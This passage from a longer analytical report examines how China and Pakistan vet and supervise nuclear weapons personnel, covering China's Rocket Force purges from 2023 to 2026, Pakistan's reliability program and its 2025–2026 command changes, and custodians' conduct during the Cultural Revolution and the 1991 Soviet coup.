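Before recruits join, officials conduct a political review of their records, families and associates. Posts with access to secrets require a stricter review. Recruits also take medical and psychological tests, but China has published no manual comparable to the American one, which sets the standard a warhead custodian must meet. Outsiders therefore can't tell how a Chinese commander would deal with a custodian's debts or depression.

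Once someone is serving, several people collect information that can affect their career. The table gives a simplified picture.

| Who | What they mainly learn | How they can block a promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Performance in training and on duty | Opposing it in the party committee |
| Commissar | Political attitudes, morale, family troubles | Opposing it as the committee's secretary |
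| Political department | Personnel files and appraisals | Leaving the name off the list |
| Discipline inspectors | Complaints about bribery or disobedience to the party | Opening an investigation |

Political staff who doubt a skilled officer can therefore stall his career even if his commander values him. Discipline inspectors have a difficult position because they answer both to the inspectors above them and to the party committee of the unit they inspect. Reforms in 2016 partly addressed this by letting the top military inspectors station their own teams in the high command's departments and the regional theater commands.

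The KGB, a separate agency, watched the Soviet army, whereas the Chinese military largely handles its own security. Its commanders, political staff and inspectors all ultimately answer to the party's Central Military Commission, chaired by the country's leader, Xi Jinping. If the commission's own members are corrupt, few people outside the military are in a position to notice.

### Where China keeps its warheads

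*China's Nuclear Warhead Storage and Handling System* (Stokes, 2010) is the standard early study of Chinese warhead custody and is based on Chinese-language sources and satellite images. Stokes found that the Rocket Force, then called the Second Artillery, kept its warheads in a centralized system separate from the missile bases that would use them. According to the abstract, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *China's Centralized Warhead Storage* (2010), it did so because of the weapons' political significance and the possible consequences of an accident or unauthorized use.

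The arrangement still seems to hold for most of the stockpile, which *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts at about 620 warheads. A dedicated unit, Base 67, oversees a central store in the Qinling mountains. Each of the six regional missile bases also has an "equipment inspection" unit that stores and transports the warheads assigned to the base's brigades.

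Custody of nuclear warheads is less divided in China than it was in the Soviet Union. The Soviet custodians belonged to a directorate outside the missile forces, whereas Base 67 and the missile brigades are both part of the Rocket Force, under the same commander and commissar. Only the Central Military Commission can order a higher alert or a launch, so a rogue Rocket Force commander would still have to persuade custodians and crews to act without its order, but he would have authority over both groups.

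Analysts describe six alert stages between routine duty and a launch. At the fourth, certain base commanders receive authority to launch, but only after the commission sends a formal order. Precise timing and instructions come at the fifth stage, and the formal order comes at the sixth. The long sequence suits China's expectation that a crisis will build slowly and its plan to absorb an attack before retaliating.

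China may now be preparing to respond faster. It has built about 350 new silos, and the Pentagon believes that more than 100 of them hold missiles. Kristensen and colleagues found no signs of widespread loading in commercial satellite images, though they could have missed it. The Pentagon also thinks China wants to be able to launch when its sensors detect incoming missiles. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, which leaves no time to fetch a warhead from the mountains. The warheads would already have to be on the missiles, which would largely end the separation between warhead custodians and launch crews.

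Submarines raise the same problem. Some American officials have told Kristensen and colleagues that Chinese missile submarines carry warheads on patrol, but nobody has confirmed it.

Kristensen and colleagues think the purge makes Xi less likely to hand warheads to the military in normal times. This is a reasonable inference, because if Xi doubts his missile officers, he can keep the warheads locked away, although China would then respond more slowly.

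### The 2023 purge

On July 31, 2023, the Rocket Force got a new commander and a new commissar. Wang Houbin, a former deputy commander of the navy, replaced Li Yuchao as commander, and Xu Xisheng, an air force officer, replaced Xu Zhongbo as commissar. Neither man had served in the force, according to the South China Morning Post's *China names General Wang Houbin as new PLA Rocket Force chief*, which called it extremely rare for Xi to replace a service's commander and commissar at the same time.

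The official announcement gave no reason for the change. According to TRT World's *'The purge'*, the newspaper's military sources said that the Central Military Commission's anti-corruption unit was investigating Li and at least two deputies. Yang (2023), in *The PLA Rocket Force Gets New Leadership*, took the choice of outsiders as confirmation of the corruption rumors. The choice suggests corruption, but a leader worried about leaks or factions might also have brought in outsiders. The party officially confirmed Li's disgrace in July 2024, when its Central Committee endorsed his expulsion.

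Days before the reshuffle, the department that buys China's weapons had asked for reports of misconduct going back to 2017. Li Shangfu, by then defense minister, had run that department from 2017 to 2022, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. He disappeared from public view and lost his post in October 2023. Fakti.bg's *Purge in Beijing! China removes two of its top generals* reports that the national legislature removed nine senior officers at the end of that year, including former Rocket Force commanders and officials involved in procurement.

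The inquiry also reached earlier commanders. VietTimes' *Trung Quốc bất ngờ công khai mở đợt tố giác tham nhũng* lists three consecutive heads of the force among those implicated: Li Yuchao, Zhou Yaning and Wei Fenghe. Wei later became defense minister, and Li Shangfu succeeded him in that post.

### Miao Hua and the expulsions of 2025

Admiral Miao Hua ran the military's Political Work Department, which oversaw political education and managed officers' careers. This effectively put him in charge of loyalty screening for the whole PLA. In November 2024 the Defense Ministry announced that he was under investigation for "serious violations of discipline", a phrase that usually means corruption but can cover almost any offense against the party.

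On October 17, 2025, the ministry announced that Miao and eight other senior officers had been expelled from the party and the military. The eight included He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Wang Houbin, who had taken over the Rocket Force 26 months earlier. Xinhua, the state news agency, said the violations by He and Miao involved "exceptionally large amounts of money", according to The American Conservative's *‘Zhang Shengmin Is Here to See You’*.

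Four of the nine were political officers: Miao, his executive deputy, and the commissars of the army and the navy. Their job was to make sure that other officers were loyal.

Wang's fall suggests that appointing outsiders may not solve the problem. He had not served in the Rocket Force before, and Xi's subordinates presumably vetted him with unusual care. But Miao was the navy's commissar from 2014 to 2017, while Wang was an officer there, and was the military's head of personnel when Wang was appointed to lead the Rocket Force. Miao may have favored him, though no official has published evidence of that, and Wang could equally have misbehaved after taking over.

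### The purge in 2026

In January 2026 the Defense Ministry placed Zhang Youxia, China's most senior officer, under investigation along with Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. Zhang's father had fought alongside Xi's in the civil war, and Xi had kept Zhang on past the usual retirement age. The Central Military Commission, which normally has seven members, now had only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who had led the military's discipline inspectors since 2017, according to The Irish Times' *Top Chinese general investigated for corruption amid escalation of military purge* (2026) and AsiaOne's *China's Xi taps new military anti-graft chief, promotes 2 generals*.

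By February, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, had counted 36 generals and lieutenant generals officially purged since 2022. It listed another 65 officers as missing or possibly purged, and calculated that 52% of the PLA's top leadership positions had been affected. *China gives suspended death sentences to two former defense ministers* (Jiang, 2026) cites these figures and reports that on May 7 a military court sentenced Wei Fenghe and Li Shangfu to death for bribery. Both sentences will become life imprisonment after two years.

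In August a court in Sichuan also sentenced a former deputy head of the civilian defense industry's state regulator to ten years in prison, according to China Daily's *Ex-defense official sentenced to 10 years in jail for bribery* (2026). At the end of that month the legislature removed Zhang Youxia and Liu from the state's version of the commission.

Rebuilding has been slow. In July 2026 Xi promoted two officers to general: Zhang Shuguang, the new head of discipline inspection, and the commander of the air force. The previous promotions, in December 2025, also went to two air force officers, according to ECNS's *Two senior PLA officers promoted to rank of general* (2026). Observers quoted in CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) said many other senior posts still appeared to have acting or unconfirmed holders in August. An online encyclopedia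 entry, *People's Liberation Army Rocket Force*, listed the commander's post as vacant in early 2026.

### Corruption, factions, leaks or disloyalty

China has published almost none of its evidence, so the explanations rest on very different kinds of source.

| Claim | Who makes it | Outside support |
|---|---|---|
| Wei Fenghe and Li Shangfu were guilty of bribery | A military court | Years of procurement inquiries fit it |
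| Faulty lids would have hindered launches from some silos | Leaked US intelligence | Satellite images fit later repairs |
| Some missiles held water instead of fuel | Leaked US intelligence | None public |
| Wei betrayed the party's trust | The party | None public |
| Zhang Youxia undermined Xi's authority | The military's newspaper | None public |
| Zhang leaked nuclear data to the United States | Unconfirmed press reports | None public |
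| The purge targets a faction | Outside analysts | Career ties among those removed |

The strongest evidence is for corruption in procurement. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that American intelligence had found silo lids that did not work properly. That spring, Kristensen and colleagues saw temporary covers over more than 30 silos in one field, too low for loading missiles but suitable for work on the lids. The evidence that missiles were filled with water is weaker. NDTV's *Behind China's Military Purge* notes that the report didn't specify the type of missile, and the three big silo fields are for solid-fuel missiles, which cannot be filled with water. Chinese speakers also describe padded or fake goods as "injected with water", so the original remark may have been figurative.

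It is harder to tell whether Xi was dismantling a rival faction. *Chinese Military Purges Raise Concerns Over Leadership Stability* (IBC World News, 2026), which relays an article in The Diplomat, reports that many of the officers whom the legislature removed in February 2026 had professional ties to leaders who had already fallen. Those ties could point to a faction, but investigators tracing bribes from one officer to the next would find the same ties, because people tend to pay their own superiors for promotion.

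The claims about leaks have the least support. Some rumors in 2023 tied the purge to a detailed study of the Rocket Force that the China Aerospace Studies Institute published in 2022. The institute works from publicly available Chinese material, so the study is not evidence of a spy.

Officials mix accusations of corruption with accusations of disloyalty. LatestLY's *China Sentences Former Defence Ministers Wei Fenghe and Li Shangfu to Death* reports that in 2024 the party said Wei's "faith has collapsed" and used a phrase that can mean betrayal of the party or being compromised by hostile forces. The court convicted him only of bribery. PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, accused Zhang and Liu of trampling on the "Chairman Responsibility System", the rule that gives Xi the final say over the military. In the same sentence, it said they had fueled "political and corruption issues" that threatened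 the party's control.

The charge against Zhang may mean that he resisted Xi's decisions, or only that he took bribes, which the party treats as a form of disloyalty. Corruption seems the best explanation for how the purge started in the Rocket Force, but it is less convincing as a full explanation for 2026, when the military's newspaper emphasized Xi's authority. The motives can also overlap. If many generals have taken bribes, Xi can choose which to investigate, and he may start with those he trusts least.

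### Patronage or late detection

The supervision arguably worked, but late. Inspectors uncovered misconduct and are still going through old contracts. Over five days in 2025, the Rocket Force disqualified 74 bid evaluators and 116 suppliers, according to the Hong Kong news site HK01, and one case concerned an evaluation from 2016. Nine years is a long time to miss a problem with a supplier, and a delay that long is worse with a commander, who could have led the force and retired in the meantime. Li Shangfu was promoted twice shortly before he was condemned, joining the Central Military Commission in 2022 and becoming defense minister in March 2023.

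Alternatively, the screening may have made matters worse. An official who both certifies officers' loyalty and decides their promotions can sell those promotions. An officer who pays for a post then has a reason to recover the money by selling posts or contracts himself.

Even moderate corruption can build up in this way. Suppose that 20% of junior officers would pay for promotion. At each step, officials sell half the places to these officers and fill the other half without regard to honesty. After one round, 60% of those promoted are willing to pay (the half who bought their places, plus 20% of the other half). After two rounds the share is 80%, and after three it is 90%, so most generals would be dishonest even though most junior officers are honest.

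If 20% of generals were corrupt, the chance that four commanders chosen independently would all be corrupt is 0.16%. If 90% were corrupt, it is 66%. The purge of four commanders in a row therefore fits a system that promotes officers through patronage much better than one with a few corrupt generals. It also fits a system in which investigators can find grounds against any general they choose. Without open trials, outsiders can't tell how many innocent officers the purge has removed.

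Either way, the commissars failed as an independent check. A unit's commissar sat on the committee responsible for its purchases, including any shaped by bribes. The services have also chosen commissars for their knowledge of equipment. Wang Jiasheng, who became the missile force's commissar in 2014, had spent his career in political posts at the armaments department, according to IDSA's *Recent Transitions in the Leadership of the PLA Rocket Forces*. That background can help a commissar spot a bad contract, but he may also know the people who signed it. Political lessons and reviews of someone's family are also unlikely to reveal engineering problems such as a faulty silo lid.

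Xi's response has included more political education. In April 2026 he sent senior officers on a ten-week course, where they studied his works, revisited their party oath and reflected on their failings late into the night. Neil Thomas of the Asia Society Policy Institute told AsiaOne that Xi seems to accept some loss of readiness now because he expects tighter political control to produce a more capable military later. The course may frighten some officers into honesty, but knowing the doctrine did not protect Miao Hua, who was in charge of political education for years before he was purged.

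Little of this concerns the people who handle the warheads. The official statements and leaks are about generals, contracts and silos, and there is no public sign that a custodian at Base 67 stole, damaged or misused a weapon. Junior people have at least gained one way to report a problem. On August 24, 2026, the military opened a telephone line for tips about Rocket Force purchasing, which will stay open until the end of November. It covers areas including construction, food and medical supplies, and asks callers for legally obtained evidence, according to Reuters' *China seeks public tips on procurement violations in elite Rocket Force*. A technician who noticed a jammed silo lid might struggle to provide such evidence, since most documents about the silo are presumably secret.

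## How Pakistan vets its nuclear personnel

Pakistan vets its nuclear personnel through a Personnel Reliability Program, which it named after the American one and partly copied from it. Pakistan's security officers look hardest for sympathy with Islamist militants, whereas China's political officers look for loyalty to the party. They do this in a country where most people are devout and Islamist parties are legal.

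The Strategic Plans Division (SPD), a military-led body that manages the nuclear arsenal from day to day, runs the program. It is also the secretariat of the National Command Authority, the committee of ministers and military chiefs that controls the weapons. Luongo and Salik reported in *Building Confidence in Pakistan's Nuclear Security* in late 2007 that the SPD oversaw a security force of 9,000 to 10,000 people under a two-star general. The force guards the nuclear sites, and counterintelligence teams look for threats from outside.

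Writers on Pakistan often distinguish two programs, a PRP for military personnel and a Human Reliability Program for scientists and other civilians. Luongo and Salik describe a single program for everyone in sensitive areas. These accounts may differ mostly in terminology. In the United States a different department runs each program, but in Pakistan the SPD has the final say on key personnel, both military and civilian.

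### From recruitment to retirement

*Inside Pakistan's Drive To Guard Its A-Bombs* (Peter Wonacott, *Wall Street Journal*, 2007) gives the fullest public account, based on interviews with officials. The table combines this account with Luongo and Salik's.

| Stage | What happens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Background checks that can take up to a year | Wonacott |
| Clearance | Inquiries by three intelligence agencies and the SPD | Luongo and Salik |
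| First months | Observation before any sensitive work | Wonacott |
| Service | New checks every two years and at each transfer, plus random ones | Luongo and Salik |
| Service | Possible psychological exams and reports from colleagues | Wonacott |
| Top posts | Tapped phones, surveillance, monitored travel abroad | Wonacott |
| Retirement from top posts | Continued surveillance, usually with an undemanding advisory job | Wonacott |

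The three agencies are Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), the country's main spy agency; Military Intelligence; and the civilian Intelligence Bureau. Screeners look into a candidate's family, education, finances, politics, religion and sexual history. The four bodies that separately clear each candidate will make the same mistakes if they all rely on the same police file or talk to the same neighbors.

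Nearly all of this account relies on statements by people who run the system or used to. Salik is a retired brigadier who had worked at the SPD, and Wonacott's main sources were Feroz Khan, a former SPD director, and a serving general who would not give his name. No outside auditor has published a check of their claims. The sources also disagree about when the program began. Wonacott dates it to 2005, while an SPD official quoted in Dawn's *'Some people sacked to keep N-programme safe'* put the start in 2003 or 2004. Pakistan may have introduced the checks piecemeal before making them a formal program.

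The same official, retired brigadier Tahir Raza Naqvi, confirmed in March 2015 that some employees had lost their jobs after failing the screening, as The Express Tribune's *Employees dismissed to keep Pakistan's nuclear programme safe* (2015) also reported. He would not say how many or why, so outsiders can't calculate even a removal rate, which Abrams could do for the American program up to 1990.

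Rules for civil nuclear plants are easier to find. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Overview of Pakistan's Nuclear Security Regime* (2024), regulations from 2019 require operators to monitor the reliability of their staff at entry and afterwards. Operators must also apply a two-person rule or equivalent surveillance whenever anyone is in a plant's most sensitive area.

### What Pakistan took from the American program

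In late 2001, Khalid Banuri, an air force officer who later became a director at the SPD, was in the United States studying how Pakistan could use a reliability program. The American government later agreed to help, and the two countries held discreet exchanges for years. Pakistan adopted both initial screening and continuous evaluation.

Pakistan changed much of the rest. Its screeners pay far less attention to drinking than American screeners do, and more to money and religious belief. This makes sense because the country severely restricts alcohol, so fewer of its personnel probably drink. But a Pakistani technician who does drink has more to hide than an American one, and could be blackmailed over it.

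The SPD and the intelligence agencies also seem to fill the role that the American PRP gives to a commander who knows the person. Pakistan's secret surveillance of senior people is closer to Soviet practice than to the PRP. An American's certification ends when he leaves nuclear work, though he must still keep secrets, whereas the SPD keeps records on everyone who has retired.

### Telling piety from extremism

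Employees may grow long beards, pray five times a day and vote for conservative Islamist politicians, according to Wonacott. The unnamed general told him that the trouble starts when people press their beliefs on others, especially at work. He cited an electronics engineer who handed out pamphlets for an ultraconservative party and coaxed colleagues into joining him at rallies in a local mosque. The engineer's superiors first moved him out of a sensitive area as a warning, then fired him, although he had broken no law. Security agents kept watching him and knew that he was tutoring students in a small room at the side of his house.

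This line between private faith and recruitment is meant to limit false positives. Very few of the program's employees would help a militant group, but many pray regularly, hold conservative views or resent American policy. If screeners treated any of these as a warning sign, almost everyone they flagged would be harmless, just as most people who fail a polygraph aren't spies.

Looking only for people who campaign at work flags fewer people by mistake, but it misses anyone who keeps quiet. Someone who plans to pass secrets to militants has every reason to keep quiet. A careful thief would not hand out pamphlets in front of his colleagues, as the engineer did.

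A better argument for removing him is that a man who wins colleagues over to a cause can build a group inside a facility, and the two-person rule gives little protection if both people belong to that group. But a ban on all political recruiting at work would deal with that danger without asking security officers to judge anyone's faith.

Pervez Hoodbhoy, a physicist at Quaid-e-Azam University in Islamabad and a critic of the nuclear program, told Wonacott that his students were more radical than an earlier generation. The university supplied many of the program's scientists. If he was right, outward signs of religious conservatism were becoming more common and therefore less useful to screeners. Applicants were also learning what screeners looked for. A 22-year-old who had applied to one of the nuclear laboratories said he prayed only twice a day, and wouldn't give his name because he believed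 he was "under observation".

Feroz Khan was confident that the system could tell a "fundo", or fundamentalist, from someone who was "simply pious". He gave no error rate, and he probably could not have known one, because nobody can count the extremists whom screeners mistook for pious men.

Screeners may also use a person's origins as a shortcut. The Washington Times (2009) quotes an analyst named Gregory as saying that the army picked its nuclear officers almost exclusively from Punjab province because it believed officers from there had fewer links with religious extremism or with the Pashtun areas near Afghanistan. If so, the army turned away dependable Pashtuns on weak evidence. Punjab is home to some of Pakistan's best-known militant groups, including Lashkar-e-Taiba. In January 2011 Mumtaz Qadri, a police guard from Punjab, killed the provincial governor he was protecting, who had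 criticized the blasphemy laws. Qadri belonged to a Sunni movement that outsiders often considered moderate.

Another doubt is that investigators from the ISI, which has backed militant groups in Afghanistan and Kashmir, may be quicker to see danger in some kinds of militancy than in others.

### Contesting a dismissal

Employees whom the screeners misjudge have little legal protection. In December 2007 President Pervez Musharraf issued an ordinance that let the National Command Authority restrict its employees' movement, communication, privacy and association. According to Dawn's *President to head Command Authority* (2007), the ordinance set prison terms of up to 25 years for breaches of national security and barred courts from reviewing the Authority's decisions except as the ordinance allowed.

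*Workers' rights* (Malik, 2016) reported in February 2016 that the Supreme Court had ruled that the employees' service rules had statutory status, which meant employees could take disputes to court. Parliament reversed the ruling by the end of the year. The *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2016* (Gazette of Pakistan, 2016) makes the rules "non-statutory", regardless of any court ruling, unless the government approves and publishes them. Parliament backdated the change to 2010.

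The need for secrecy gives the government some reason to keep such cases out of open court. But John VanderMolen won reinstatement in the United States because judges could review how the Air Force had removed him. A Pakistani engineer dismissed over his beliefs would find it much harder to get that kind of review.

### Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood

Pakistan built its personnel reliability program after two scandals. One was A.Q. Khan's sale of nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, which became public in 2004. The other involved Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a retired director at the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission who had once proposed drawing energy from djinns, which are spirits in Islamic tradition.

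In 2001 Mahmood and another retired scientist, Abdul Majid, met Osama bin Laden while doing charity work in Afghanistan. Pakistan detained them after the September 11 attacks, acting on tips from American intelligence. Both denied passing on anything sensitive, but Pakistani officials told Wonacott that Mahmood had sketched a diagram of a nuclear bomb for bin Laden. Intelligence agents later described the diagram as absurdly basic.

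Mahmood said that he explained to bin Laden how hard it would be to enrich uranium, and that bin Laden asked what he could do if he already had some. Mahmood failed several polygraph tests, which is weak evidence by itself. Neither he nor Majid was a weapons designer, though they knew enough to help someone make a bomb that scatters radioactive material. In January 2002 the authorities moved them to house arrest, partly because a trial might have revealed nuclear secrets.

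Mahmood had held a sensitive post, but he left before the reliability program existed, so his case is evidence against the older clearances. Officials could have learned of his unusual opinions without a secret investigation, because he had made them public. But no one was responsible for watching him after he retired. Even a good program for serving staff would have missed his trip, which probably explains why the SPD now keeps monitoring senior people after they retire.

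Giving retired scientists advisory jobs provides them with an income and makes them easier to monitor. Luongo and Salik expected this to get harder as more scientists left. Pakistan had discussed alternatives with the United States, including retraining scientists for other fields.

### Attacks on military bases

Militants have repeatedly attacked Pakistan's armed forces, sometimes with help from inside. In October 2009 ten gunmen in army uniforms got into the army's headquarters in Rawalpindi and held out for 22 hours. *Defending the Arsenal* (Hersh, 2009) puts the death toll at 23. The uniforms alone don't prove that the gunmen had inside help, because anyone can obtain one. Hersh thought the evidence of such help was clearer when gunmen killed a general in Islamabad soon afterwards, because they knew his route in advance.

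In August 2012 militants attacked the air base at Kamra for the third time in five years. News reports speculated that the base held nuclear weapons, but the Arms Control Association published an analysis stating that it did not, and American officials saw no threat to the arsenal.

The clearest case of inside help came on September 6, 2014, when militants tried to seize the frigate *Zulfiqar* at the naval dockyard in Karachi. Serving and former navy men took part, and al-Qaeda's South Asian branch claimed the attack. The defense minister told parliament that the attackers could not have got in without help from inside. A naval court later sentenced five officers to death.

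No public evidence shows that anyone vetted for nuclear duty took part in any of these attacks, or that the frigate carried nuclear weapons. This is only mildly reassuring, because Pakistan doesn't disclose whom it has certified, so outsiders probably wouldn't learn if a certified person had been involved. The Karachi attack shows that officers with militant sympathies could pass the navy's ordinary screening, and the SPD recruits its military personnel from the same armed forces.

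### Confidence and doubt

In November 2007 Admiral Michael Mullen, then the most senior American military officer, said he saw no sign that Pakistan's weapons were in jeopardy. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security in Pakistan* describes Western fears as "grossly exaggerated" and warns that they could lead Pakistan to focus on keeping Americans out rather than on internal threats. Optimists can also point to safeguards that don't depend on what personnel believe. Pakistan is thought to store its warheads in pieces, apart from the missiles and aircraft, and its officials have said since 2004 that every warhead has a coded lock.

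An analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center is more skeptical. It describes two networks of nuclear insiders since September 2001 that were helping outsiders build bombs, and notes that the United States had to act to break them up because Pakistan had not caught them. This is a serious criticism of the old system but a weaker one of the new program, because both networks came to light before the program was fully in place.

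The lack of a known case since then supports the optimists a little, though secrecy would hide a minor lapse more easily than a major one. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025) assigns lower confidence to its estimates for Pakistan than to those for most other nuclear states because accurate data are so scarce. Outsiders can safely conclude that Pakistan now has a system where it used to have scattered clearances, but they cannot tell how well it works.

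### The 2025 changes to nuclear command

For years the SPD was part of the armed forces' joint headquarters, under the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee. Feroz Khan (2020) described the SPD and that headquarters as holding authority over all nuclear matters on the prime minister's behalf. The chairman was a general of the same rank as the army chief and, at least formally, was not appointed by him.

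Pakistan abolished the chairman's post in November 2025 through the 27th amendment to its constitution. The cabinet approved the amendment on November 8 and the president signed it on November 13, according to Chatham House's *Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025). The army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, also became Chief of the Defense Forces, which put him above the navy and the air force.

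The Commander of the National Strategic Command, a new post, now oversees the strategic forces of all three services. The *Pakistan Army (Amendment) Act, 2025* (Gazette of Pakistan, 2025) allows the prime minister to appoint one of the army's generals to the post for three years, on the army chief's recommendation. The prime minister can apparently reject a nominee but can't choose someone the army chief has not proposed. No court may question the appointment.

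The post stayed empty until July 24, 2026, when it went to General Aamer Raza. He had never served in the SPD or in the army's strategic forces, and he was eighth in seniority among the lieutenant generals, according to Zee News' *After Asim Munir, who is Gen Syed Aamer Raza?*. Banerji (2026), in *Pakistan Names New Nuclear Command Chief*, attributes the promotion partly to loyalty. In May 2023, after a crowd attacked the Lahore corps commander's residence, the army sacked the commander and replaced him with Raza. Banerji thinks Raza proved himself to Munir in the turmoil that followed.

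Banerji once ran the Pakistan desk of India's foreign intelligence service, so he knows the subject but is hardly neutral. He infers his explanation from Raza's career. Raza had also been chief of the general staff and had helped set up a new rocket force, both ordinary professional reasons to promote him.

Parliament amended the nuclear law on August 20, 2026. The National Assembly of Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026) gives Munir the functions that the abolished post of chairman had in the National Command Authority, and gives Raza's post its own seat. The prime minister still chairs the Authority, which keeps the final say over nuclear use. A second law passed that day lets the Chief of the Defense Forces discharge military personnel or keep them in service, according to Arab News' *Pakistan parliament gives chief of defense forces operational command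 over military* (2026).

Neither law mentions the criteria for vetting, but the people who apply them now have different superiors. Banerji expects the SPD's director general to report to Raza, who was appointed on Munir's recommendation. Munir could also dismiss a military custodian whom the SPD had cleared.

### What is known about India

India has published even less than Pakistan about how it screens people for nuclear weapons work. Its government has said that it checks the backgrounds of nuclear staff, but it has published no manual or count of removals. Indian officials may have felt less need to explain their screening because India had no scandal like A.Q. Khan's.

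How Pakistan stores its nuclear weapons is better documented than how it vets the people who handle them. Civilian scientists have traditionally kept the nuclear cores while the military's Strategic Forces Command keeps the missiles, much like the Soviet arrangement. As in China, missile submarines weaken this separation if they carry warheads on patrol.

The known insider incidents took place at civil power plants. In November 2009, someone put radioactive heavy water into a drinking-water cooler at the Kaiga plant in southern India, contaminating dozens of workers. In October 2014, a guard at the Kalpakkam nuclear complex shot and killed three colleagues. No one has shown that religion or politics had anything to do with either incident, and screening for extremists would probably have missed both.

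## Whom custodians obeyed when the leadership was divided

Pakistan's nuclear custodians have new superiors but still know whose orders to obey. A coup or civil conflict can leave custodians unsure. Reliability screening selects people who follow legitimate orders, but it doesn't help them determine which of two rivals is legitimate. Harold Hering, who asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, didn't face this problem because nobody disputed who the president was.

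According to *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013), four of the nine states known to have built nuclear weapons went through a severe political crisis that affected the security of the weapons or control over their use: China, France, Pakistan and the Soviet Union.

### China's Cultural Revolution

When Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966, he urged young Red Guards to attack "revisionists" in the party and the state. Few people openly challenged Mao's authority, but rival factions all claimed to act for him, so a guard at a nuclear plant could not settle a dispute by asking who was loyal to Mao.

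China kept its few warheads in Qinghai province, near the 221 Factory, where scientists developed and built them. Their custodian was 22 Base, the forerunner of today's Base 67. According to Mark Stokes's chapter on China in Sokolski and Tertrais, the base answered to the military's commission for defense science and joined the missile force only in 1979. A missile commander who joined a faction before then would therefore have had no authority over the warheads.

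The factory's engineers split into rival factions in September 1966. In January 1967, Mao's nephew led a group of radicals from a military institute in Harbin who set out to occupy nuclear facilities. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the nuclear program, had them intercepted. In February, some of the factory's radicals helped to occupy the provincial newspaper's building in Xining. The army retook it on February 23, killing 169 people.

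On March 5, at Nie's urging, Premier Zhou Enlai authorized martial law in Qinghai and sent the army to take control of the factory. The officer in charge, Jia Qianrui, had chosen the sites for storing warheads. China tested its first hydrogen bomb three months later, so the army had restored enough order for the work to continue.

Zhou and Nie could not protect everyone. In June 1968, members of a faction at the missile ministry beat to death Yao Tongbin, a leading specialist in rocket materials. Zhou then ordered protection for other key scientists. Attacks like this removed skilled people for political reasons and gave their colleagues an incentive to put a faction's approval ahead of technical judgment.

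According to Stokes, the regional military commander in Xinjiang, Wang Enmao, threatened in February 1967 to seize the Lop Nor test base unless Mao restrained the Red Guards. The introduction to the same book describes an indirect threat around December 1966 and leaves some doubt about whether Wang made it. If he did, he seems to have been using the base to bargain with Mao. There is no sign that he tried to take it.

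Another dispute concerns a test on October 27, 1966, when China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead over populated areas. Stokes writes that radical calls to speed up the program inspired the missile force to conduct the test, and that some people thought it was unauthorized. Kulacki (2015), in *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles*, rejects this. Chinese histories show that Zhou chaired the meeting that approved the test on March 11, before the Cultural Revolution began, and that Mao also authorized it. Officials feared that Red Guards would delay the test by commandeering the train that was to bring the warhead from Qinghai. Managers there telephoned Zhou for help, and Nie asked him to ban protests and public denunciations within the nuclear complex.

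Kulacki's version is more convincing, because he identifies a specific meeting and because the only source Stokes cites for the claim is an article by Nie that describes a careful approval process. But Kulacki acknowledges that the Chinese histories are state-authorized and that independent scholars can't check the documents behind them. Official historians have good reason to portray the leaders as in control.

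The least is known about the custodians themselves. No published account describes them handing a warhead to a faction or refusing a faction's demand for one. They may have been disciplined, or nobody may have tested their discipline.

In October 1969 Defense Minister Lin Biao cited the danger of a Soviet attack and put the armed forces on higher alert, apparently without asking Mao, who was furious. The order must have looked proper to the officers who received it, since Lin was both defense minister and Mao's chosen successor. Around the same time, Jia began moving the central warhead store to the Qinling mountains, farther from both the factory's factions and the Soviet border. Stokes thinks either the factions or the Soviet threat could explain the move, but officials had already listed the area as a possible site in 1958.

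### The Soviet coup of August 1991

On August 18, 1991, a group of Soviet leaders that included the vice-president, the prime minister, Defense Minister Dmitry Yazov and KGB chairman Vladimir Kryuchkov confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday house at Foros in Crimea. The next morning they announced that an emergency committee had taken power and claimed that Gorbachev was ill. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, called it a coup.

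Custodians from the 12th Main Directorate still looked after the stored warheads, while missile and submarine crews controlled the weapons that were ready to fire. The president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff each had a portable console, known as a Cheget, that linked them to these forces.

Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet diplomat, describes in his chapter of Sokolski and Tertrais how Gorbachev lost control of his nuclear console during the August 1991 coup. The officers who carried it were supposed to obey only him, but they could reach him only through his bodyguards, who worked for the KGB. At 4:32 p.m. on August 18, the plotters cut the communications. A general in the plot told the officers not to worry about it. The next day their commander flew to Foros and took them and the console back to Moscow. In all, Gorbachev was without control of it for about 73 hours.

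With the president out of contact, whoever held the other two consoles had more power. They could raise the alert level and, if the warning system detected an attack, order a launch. It is unclear whether they could have ordered one without such a warning. Only three people had to cooperate to isolate the president and take over this system: the KGB's chairman, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff.

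According to one account, the commanders of the missile forces, the air force and the navy agreed to cut the plotters off from the nuclear command system. The air force commander, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, openly refused the committee's orders. The missile commander, Yuri Maksimov, visibly lowered the alert level of his mobile missiles, supposedly to reassure Washington. But one author thinks Maksimov brought the missiles back to their garrisons so he could supervise the crews.

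A navigator at an air base near Khabarovsk told Sokov that on the morning of August 19 custodians loaded nuclear weapons onto the regiment's aircraft, for the first time he could remember. The crews received envelopes with arming codes and targets, and had to be ready to take off within an hour of an order. After an hour the alert was relaxed to four hours' notice. A submarine commander has also said that the Northern Fleet's missile submarines went on alert that day.

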